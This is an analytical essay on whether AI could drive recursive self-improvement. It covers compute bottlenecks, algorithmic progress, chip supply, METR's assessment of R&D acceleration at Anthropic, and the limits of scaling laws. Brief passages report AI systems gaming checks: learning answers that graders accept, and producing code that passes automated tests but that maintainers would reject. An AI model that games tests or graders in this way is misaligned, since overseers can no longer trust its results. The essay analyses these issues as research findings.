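Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought far more computation for each researcher, and they did. Each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computation went with about 2.6 per cent more computation per researcher. On this estimate the two are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

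Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, replacing the amount of experiment compute with the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. They estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because they measure the price of computation differently. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computation and a shrinking share on wages. The first version uses the price of a calculation, which was falling, so the shift looks like companies readily switching to the cheaper input. The second uses the price of one experiment at the scale of a frontier model, which rose faster than wages because those models grew so quickly. By that measure, companies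 spent a growing share of their money on an input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could badly distort the second estimate. The one-third figure is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10 per cent. A wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed the same, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it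 did. The first estimate is fragile too. A different way of calculating the price of computation lowers it from 2.6 to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements.

Those who expect an explosion reply that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. An experiment at a thousandth of the frontier scale uses a thousandth of the computing power, so a company could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but point out that a fixed advantage doesn't remove the limit. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. More efficient training doesn't remove the limit either if it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and frontier models by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues suggest other ways to get around the limit, such as research directions that need less computing power,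 but call the evidence mixed.

If frontier experiments are essential, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, and the loop then fades as ideas get harder to find. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in its November 2026 assessment, but that is weak evidence about this limit. As the table shows, when research labour only doubles, the result is nearly the same whether labour and computing power are complements or substitutes. The results differ enormously only after a much larger increase in labour.

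### Methods that work best at large scale

Small experiments are a poor guide if a new method's advantage grows with the size of the model. A widely used estimate is that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from.

Researchers started with a small transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones. Most of the individual improvements saved less than half the computing power. Improvements also overlapped, so their combined effect was much smaller than the product of their separate effects. Together, all the improvements they tested at small scale gave less than a tenfold gain.

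They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward. They trained both at several sizes, up to about 29 million weights. To reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. By extending these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a total gain of about 3,360 times:

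- The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better balance between the number of weights and the amount of data contributed a factor of 3.7.
- Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of about 2.6.

The gains from the switch to transformers and from the better balance both depend on scale. Together they make up 88 per cent of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. So some of the progress that looks like the work of researchers came from companies buying more chips, which made an existing invention more valuable. If so, the historical record overstates how much progress research alone would bring on a fixed supply of chips, and estimates of loop gain based on that record would be too high. A company short of computing power could also overlook a major invention, because its benefits would look modest in small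 trials.

A company with a fixed supply of chips could still gain a lot from new ideas. On these figures, a company that had the computing power of 2023 but still used LSTMs could have become hundreds of times more efficient by switching designs, though it couldn't have expected the advantage to keep growing afterwards.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a simple formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

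capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further doesn't increase capability until the company gets more training compute, so the loop stops. But they also offer a more optimistic explanation for the finding. Companies may have discovered methods that suit large scale because they were expanding their computing power every year and had little reason to look for other kinds. A company that couldn't expand might look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

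Gundlach and colleagues' results rely on extrapolating from very small models, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs. The study also ends in 2023, before most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning. It is stronger evidence that scale matters than that the exact figure is 88 per cent.

### Chips, power and factories

More chips would relieve both problems, but supply responds slowly to demand. A developer can start using improved software almost immediately, while manufacturers need years to build and equip an advanced chip factory and depend on specialised machines from very few suppliers. The chips then need data centres, cooling and electricity, and a new power station or grid connection can also take years. In the short run, a company that offers more money mostly gets chips that another buyer would have had. AI might shorten the design work, but workers still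 have to put up the buildings and test the machines.

The supply of computing power has still been growing quickly, thanks to companies' earlier investments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Even this would be very slow compared with a very fast software loop. If research went ten times faster than today, it would make nearly six years' worth of progress at today's pace in the seven months that computing capacity takes to double.

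Growth at this rate also requires money and permission. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Eventually, AI companies might need more investment than the whole economy can supply.

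Chan and colleagues reply that AI already helps to design chips and could speed up robotics, which might automate chip production. They cite a theoretical model in which automating both hardware and software research fast enough leads to an explosion despite the bottlenecks. There is little evidence yet on how fast such automation would be. The supply of hardware delays any loop that needs more of it, and limits a loop running on existing chips if better software alone can't keep it going.

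Training takes time even when there are enough chips. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, which delays every round of improvement that requires a new base model. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, though it is unclear how much they can improve it this way.

### Checking whether an answer is right

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer automatically, as it can for many mathematics problems. Each check uses few resources, so developers can train the model on a huge number of problems. The checks are also reliable, so the model learns to solve the problems instead of learning to give wrong answers that a grader would accept. Code has similar advantages when it has good tests.

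A research plan is much harder to check. Its value may become clear only after months of work and an expensive training run, and a good result may be due largely to luck. Another model can grade the plan immediately, but training will then favour plans that the grader scores highly, whether or not they would work.

Automatic checking matters more as human data runs short. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Experts may also find it hard to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. Models can produce their own training material where a program can check the results, but elsewhere a shortage of data could slow or stop the loop.

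*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, November 2026) argues that people are drawing too broad a conclusion from progress on checkable tasks. Salvaggio accepts that the gains in coding and mathematics are real, and attributes many of them to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. But he argues that progress on these tasks doesn't imply progress on everything else a model would need to improve itself, such as noticing that a line of research has failed. He cites the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did well at engineering but badly at open research questions.

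Salvaggio also worries about a lack of variety. Today's agents are usually copies of the same model, so a closed loop would keep feeding them work like their own. He compares this to the feedback that builds to a screech when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker.

High scores on checkable tasks don't establish that an AI has good research judgement, but its judgement may still be improving. AI research is also easier to check than most sciences, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. Judgement may be partly checkable too, since companies have records of past experiments and could train a model to predict the results. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

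Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where checking takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. That would limit progress to the speed of those tests. This limit would stop the loop only if further progress depended on a kind of judgement that no available training could give AI.

### Lossy self-improvement

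Even where a score is available, agents may run out of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The result for agents comes from a single run, and newer models might get further before they level off.

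Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects many such losses. In March 2026 he proposed the term "lossy self-improvement" for a process in which models become central to building their successors but friction prevents runaway improvement. He thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

One thing that slows the loop is that AI is best at improving a single number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, Lambert says, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement about automated searches for better model designs when he was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, but says those searches never changed his job.

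Another limit is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher can easily direct three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of useful tasks for 300 or 400 every day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. People will also continue to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, though he considers this a smaller obstacle. He thinks all of these obstacles reflect what Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake", the tendency of each advance in understanding intelligence to make the next one harder.

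Losses like these multiply round the loop. If an improvement passes through four steps and each passes on 80 per cent of the benefit, only 41 per cent reaches the end. That would cut a loop gain of 1.5 to about 0.6, so progress would fade, but it would cut a gain of 3 only to about 1.2, so progress would still accelerate. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but doesn't estimate their total size, so his argument supports a slower loop better than it supports his prediction of roughly linear progress.

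### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad brings several of these limits together in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He is arguing against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. To get that far, growth would have to stay very fast through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad thinks that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that what we know about growth counts against it:

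1. Good ideas become harder to find.
2. A process with many parts can go only as fast as its bottlenecks allow.
3. Physical resources limit how far computing power can grow.
4. Intelligence may grow much more slowly than the inputs behind it. Computing power has increased exponentially for decades without a matching increase in what computers can do.

He also argues that the best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't overcome these difficulties. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, for example, assumes that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, which is what sceptics doubt.

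The fourth point is the easiest to answer, because intelligence has no natural unit. Suppose each doubling of a model's training compute adds one point to a capability index. The index rises slowly compared with computing power, but each point might still double the amount of research the model can do. Cunningham and colleagues note that loop gain is the same whichever scale one uses. If capability grows more slowly on one scale, each unit on that scale is worth more to research.

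The best answer to the other three is to make a more modest claim, that an explosion can be important without continuing through many orders of magnitude. Chan and colleagues define an explosion as an acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less. They average estimates from three areas of AI research, in which doubling research effort yields 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of software quality. At those rates, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

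This answer counters the view that diminishing returns rule out an explosion, but it doesn't meet Thorstad's demand for strong evidence. The ranges of uncertainty for two of the three areas extend below 1, where progress would fade. The calculation also assumes that no other bottleneck appears, though experiments, training time and chip supply are the ones most likely to appear during such a burst. Thorstad's case is therefore strong against growth through many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against a burst lasting a year or two. How long a burst could last depends largely on how far researchers can go without more frontier-scale experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

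## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

A burst of faster progress would probably begin inside AI companies, where outsiders can see little of it. The companies have trouble measuring it too, because "AI has made us faster" can mean three things: people finish tasks more quickly, they produce more code, or the company's models improve more quickly. Recursive self-improvement depends on how quickly the models improve, but the other two are easier to measure.

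AI can speed up coding a lot while speeding up overall work, and the improvement of AI models, much less. Suppose an engineer spends half her week writing code, and AI lets her write it four times as fast. If she keeps coding and other work in the same proportion, she does 1.6 times as much of both. If she spends all the time she saves on writing more code, she produces four times as much code but does no more of anything else. If everyone at the company does 1.6 times as much work, but half of the improvement in its models comes from buying more chips, the models improve only 1.3 times as fast.

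### Developers who felt faster than they were

METR (2025) ran a randomised trial to find out how AI affected experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* (in Japanese) describes the method. Sixteen developers, who had all contributed to large projects for several years, listed tasks they needed to do, from fixing bugs to adding features. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

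The developers' tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20 per cent.

One participant, Quentin Anthony, compared using AI to repeatedly pressing a button because it is more fun than doing the work, even though each press has only a 1 per cent chance of solving the whole problem. Nate Rush, who helped run the study, told IBM that the results did not yet explain why the developers misjudged their speed so badly.

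The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. METR called it a snapshot of early 2025, and the developers in the study knew their code unusually well, so AI had less to add. The error in their own estimates matters more, because companies still learn about the effects of AI largely by asking their staff.

METR (2026) had a different problem in a new study in late 2025, because some developers held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

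This kind of selection makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the others. If she submits only the others, the trial will show no speedup. Timing single tasks is also unreliable when a developer runs several agents at once, because each task may take longer from start to finish even though she completes more of them in a day.

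A survey avoids this selection problem, but it depends on the same sort of self-assessment that was so far off in the 2025 trial. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers how much more value they produced because of AI tools, as well as how they spent their time. Time saved can overstate value. An engineer might use AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, but if she wouldn't have bothered to make it without AI, it was probably not worth a day of her time. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, the 349 respondents reported a median change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR sees reasons to doubt that the change was that large.

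Anthropic's staff have given higher estimates, including the fourfold gain in output that Cunningham and colleagues thought very likely too high. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in the company's February 2026 risk report. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

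### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. In a July note, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

A simple calculation shows how eight times as much code could only about double a researcher's output. Suppose that each 1 per cent increase in code raises output by s per cent, where s is the fraction of the work that coding made up beforehand. If coding was half of the work, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If it was a third, output doubles. If it was a fifth, output rises by a factor of about 1.5.

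Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. His calculation treats extra code as a partial substitute for other work, such as thinking about which experiment to run. A commenter on his note on LessWrong, a forum, considered the opposite case, in which every result needs fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding originally took half the time, even instant coding could then at most double the output of either code or research. An eightfold increase would be possible only if engineers now wrote much more code for each result.

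They probably do, but the extra code might be worth a lot or very little. Another commenter said they could try out more product ideas in code more easily, but found good ones about as often as before. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, a 180 per cent rise in coding activity led to only 30 per cent more releases, which suggests that much of the extra code has little value. The eightfold figure is good evidence that AI changed how Anthropic's engineers work, but it doesn't show whether their research went 1.5 or three times as fast.

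### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the speed of model improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

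The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic let it see:

- benchmark scores for models the company had not released;
- historical records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and headcount;
- counts of code, and spending on AI agents over time;
- staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

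METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times. The interviews covered a broad range of subjects agreed beforehand, but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this mainly on the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it estimates have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

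Accounts of the assessment give several ranges, which measure different kinds of uncertainty:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | METR's estimate of how much faster AECI has grown since October 2025 |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The estimates METR got by analysing the data in different ways |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate when it included models from all developers |
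| 1.3 to 3 times | Values for the true acceleration that would not surprise METR |

METR describes the range from 1.3 to 3 as a judgement based on all the evidence, although Thezvi calls it a confidence interval. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project share the central conclusion, but they still disagree with each other and remain very uncertain.

### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's models started improving faster. That makes the result more remarkable. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, so other inputs would have to increase a great deal to double the overall pace.

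For a rough estimate, suppose that growth in training compute supplied half of earlier progress and still supplies the same amount. For total progress to be 1.9 times as fast, everything else has to contribute 2.8 times as much as before, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9. "Everything else" includes better algorithms, data and training tasks, which are the parts AI can help with.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Extra staff, more computing power for experiments or a few unusually good ideas could each produce the same rise in scores. The estimate relies on judgement because there is no way to run a controlled comparison of Anthropic's progress over the same year without Claude.

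Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions. This fits Anthropic's own index, in which most work still involves close human direction. But METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had multiplied their own productivity by far more than two. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures came mostly from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers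 and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

The two figures could both be right. In the earlier formula for combining research labour with experiment compute, if the two are complements with equal weights and a σ of 0.5, multiplying labour by 12 without adding compute multiplies research effort by only 1.8. But if σ is 1, research effort is multiplied by 3.5, so the polls can be right only if compute is already a serious constraint or Anthropic's research has sped up by much more than METR estimates. It is more plausible that the staff overestimated.

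METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It concluded that there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so it is one of the hardest for others to assess.

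### How far outsiders can check the result

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. In return, METR could publish its main conclusions and state which ones depended on the redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern if the speedup is dangerous, but withholding the details also means that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal.

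Thezvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures. But METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine them. The redactions are therefore a reason for more uncertainty in both directions.

Even the published index depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test. METR calls three of them Model 2 (which finished training in July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). As thezvi grants, someone who looks only at released models can argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its earlier pace.

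That argument matters because a single jump can look like a lasting acceleration. If scores normally rise by 10 points a year and one new model adds an extra 9, scores rise by 19 points that year, as they would if the pace had nearly doubled. The following year they would rise by only 10 again. The unreleased models are evidence against a single jump, because they continued the faster trend after Mythos. But their scores cover only a few months, and Anthropic supplied them.

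Another reason for caution is that AECI mostly measures work that a computer can check, which is also where reinforcement learning is most effective. In a March 2026 research note, METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. If models have improved faster at passing tests than at producing work people would accept, an index of test results will exaggerate the gain. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and is less sure about anything broader.

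Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, for several reasons METR lists, which would inflate the estimated acceleration. If the company would ordinarily have gained 12 points a year instead of 10, a current rate of 19 would be an acceleration of about 1.6 times. Including models from all developers also lowers the estimate, to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's early scores were too low or because other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

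METR's estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, further automation could speed up research more, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely. A lasting doubling is plausible, but an outsider who gave more weight to the 1.4 estimate and to the short run of new models could reasonably estimate a speedup closer to 1.5 times.

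### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been publishing lower figures. The company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", although both are true of 1.97.

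In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

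In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Thezvi reports that the card includes an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times. METR's headline finding six weeks later is fairly consistent with Anthropic's, despite appearing to contradict it, because the two concern different questions and rest on different data.

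The first difference is that Anthropic's card covered only the speedup caused by AI, whereas METR's figure of 1.9 covers every cause. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it adds about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's central figures therefore also put the speedup from AI below two, though its ranges extend well above that.

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-times acceleration Anthropic had reported in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae attributes the difference to METR's inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not yet released. A company also can't call a speedup sustained after only a few months.

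Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose colleagues carried out the assessment, went further than the report. Based on her reading of it and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Because the central estimate is so close to two, her conclusion could depend on whether one counts all the acceleration or only the part AI caused.

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy. That analysis would be most useful if it included some of the evidence needed to separate AI's contribution from other factors.

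### A doubling is not a self-sustaining loop

A company could get one large speedup from AI and then stay at the new speed. Progress that is twice as fast therefore does not mean that loop gain is two, or even above one.

METR's figures allow a rough update of the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI makes total progress 1.7 times as fast, and growth in compute supplied half of the earlier progress, AI has multiplied the other half by about 2.4. This is an increase of about 5.6 per cent a point, compounded over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Multiplying by 6.5, as before, gives a loop gain of about 0.36.

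This could be too high, because Anthropic's unreleased models are presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It could also be too low, because some research effort is duplicated, so effort has to rise by more than the pace of progress does. Correcting for this with a λ of 0.7 would give a loop gain of about 0.5. Without that correction, loop gain would reach 1 only if nearly all of AI's benefit had come within the last six points. This is possible, since METR thinks AI's contribution has grown recently, but METR's published evidence doesn't establish it.

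### Progress across the whole industry

AI progress has accelerated before, for reasons mostly unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The length of task AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40 per cent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning.

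That was before Anthropic had released even a preview of Claude Code. A new training method can evidently speed up progress greatly by itself, which is a good reason not to credit AI with every later acceleration. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the doubling it reports at Anthropic is in addition to most of this earlier change.

The industry shows no clear second acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. This is weaker evidence against METR's result than it may seem, because Epoch's index covers models that outsiders can test, while METR's estimate relies on models that Anthropic had not released. One company can also speed up without the whole frontier doing so, particularly if it had been behind. Once Anthropic releases models as capable as those METR saw, Epoch can test them independently,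 and the industry trend should steepen if their AECI scores are a fair guide.

Epoch AI's index, like Anthropic's, is biased towards work that is easy to check. In a study of several measures of AI capability, Epoch warned that there may not have been the same speedup on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Counting discoveries is one way to avoid relying on benchmarks. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 study for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. A discovery is harder to dismiss than a test score, because someone has found a real software flaw or proved a real theorem. But the count also depends on how many people are looking and how much computing power they use, and discoveries in mathematics or cybersecurity don't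 necessarily help anyone build a better model. New algorithms are more relevant to the feedback loop, but AI companies have good commercial reasons not to publish their most useful ones.

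## Why a model's abilities cannot yet be derived from its design

METR had to rely on test results to judge how good Anthropic's new models were, whereas an engineer can often calculate how well an ordinary tool will work before anyone builds it.

Consider a microwave oven that delivers 1,000 watts to 250 g of water. A watt is one joule per second, and each gram of water needs about 4.19 joules to warm by 1 °C. Warming all of it by 60 °C therefore takes:

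250 × 4.19 × 60 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 63 seconds

Because energy is conserved, no redesign at that power can heat the water faster. A new turntable might spread the heat more evenly, but the water would still need 63 seconds. A faster oven needs more power, and an engineer can calculate the limit on that too. A British wall socket supplies about 3,000 watts, so an oven running directly from one needs at least 21 seconds.

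Similar reasoning explains why microwave ovens don't brown meat. Browning needs about 140 °C, and a wet surface stays near 100 °C until its water has boiled away. Manufacturers therefore know some of an oven's limits before they build it, although they still have to test how evenly it heats food of different shapes and in different positions.

No AI developer can do a comparable calculation for a model. Its design doesn't show whether it will be able to find the fault in a failed experiment, or which mathematical problems will be too hard for it.

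### A known procedure with an unknown result

The procedure for training an AI model is well understood, although people often say that nobody understands how AI works. Engineers specify an architecture (the form of the calculation), the data and the rule for adjusting the weights, and they can state every arithmetic operation in that rule. A student with enough paper and time could carry out one adjustment by hand.

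Engineers can't explain the model that training produces. Simpler methods also fit numbers to data, but their results can be easy to understand. An estate agent who fits a straight line to local house prices might get a base price of £50,000 plus £3,000 for each square metre. Both numbers have obvious meanings, and the agent can see that the formula ignores gardens. A large language model has billions of fitted numbers and uses each one in many different calculations, so hardly any has a meaning that a person could state, and nobody can read through them to learn what the model will get wrong.

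Goodfire, an interpretability research company, points out that researchers have complete access to a model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). They can record every step that led to a particular word. But they don't have a way to turn billions of steps into an explanation short enough to understand and general enough to apply to other questions.

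A model's design does set some limits. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a task with a given number of sequential steps might need a model with at least about that many layers, the successive stages of its calculation. The design also limits storage, so a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights can hold at most 200 gigabytes of information.

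These limits are sound, but developers can get around them. A model can write its intermediate steps as text and read them back in, which lets it take more steps than it has layers. A model that can search the web doesn't need to have memorised an answer. The limits also don't show which of the many tasks within them a model will be able to do.

### What a scaling law predicts

The most reliable forecasts in AI come from scaling laws, which predict a model's prediction error, called the loss. The loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p is 0.9, it is 0.11. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

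According to Wei and colleagues, researchers have shown that such curves hold over a range of more than ten million to one. A developer can use them to notice when a training run is going badly.

But the average loss covers everything in the text, including spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and that a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1. The larger model now usually gets arithmetic right, but its average loss is only about 0.0002 lower, a change nobody would notice in a total of around 2. A developer can therefore predict the next model's loss very accurately and still not know which new tasks it will be able to do.

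### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, which they called emergent abilities. On one set of simple arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then the score rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at about 10²³ operations. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' list.

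Developers who know a model's design as well as anyone can still misjudge what limits its abilities, as GPT-3's developers did with a test called Word in Context. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3, when given one example, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected its architecture or training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that read text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3, with at least about eight times as much compute, and the largest version beat chance without that change.

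The size at which an ability appears can also change. Wei and colleagues describe a method of training models to follow instructions. It made models with 8 billion weights or fewer perform worse, and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got the behaviour from smaller models with a different architecture.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation, that researchers had created many of the jumps by the way they scored the answers. Suppose that a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is p, and errors on different digits are independent, its chance of getting full credit is p¹⁰. In the following illustration, the loss on each digit halves whenever the model becomes ten times larger:

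| Weights | Loss per digit | Chance that a digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 | 30% | 7.0 | 0.0006% |
| 10 billion | 0.6 | 55% | 4.5 | 0.2% |
| 100 billion | 0.3 | 74% | 2.6 | 5% |
| 1 trillion | 0.15 | 86% | 1.4 | 22% |
| 10 trillion | 0.075 | 93% | 0.7 | 47% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the first row to the last. But on a test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would probably both score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly somewhere above 10 billion weights.

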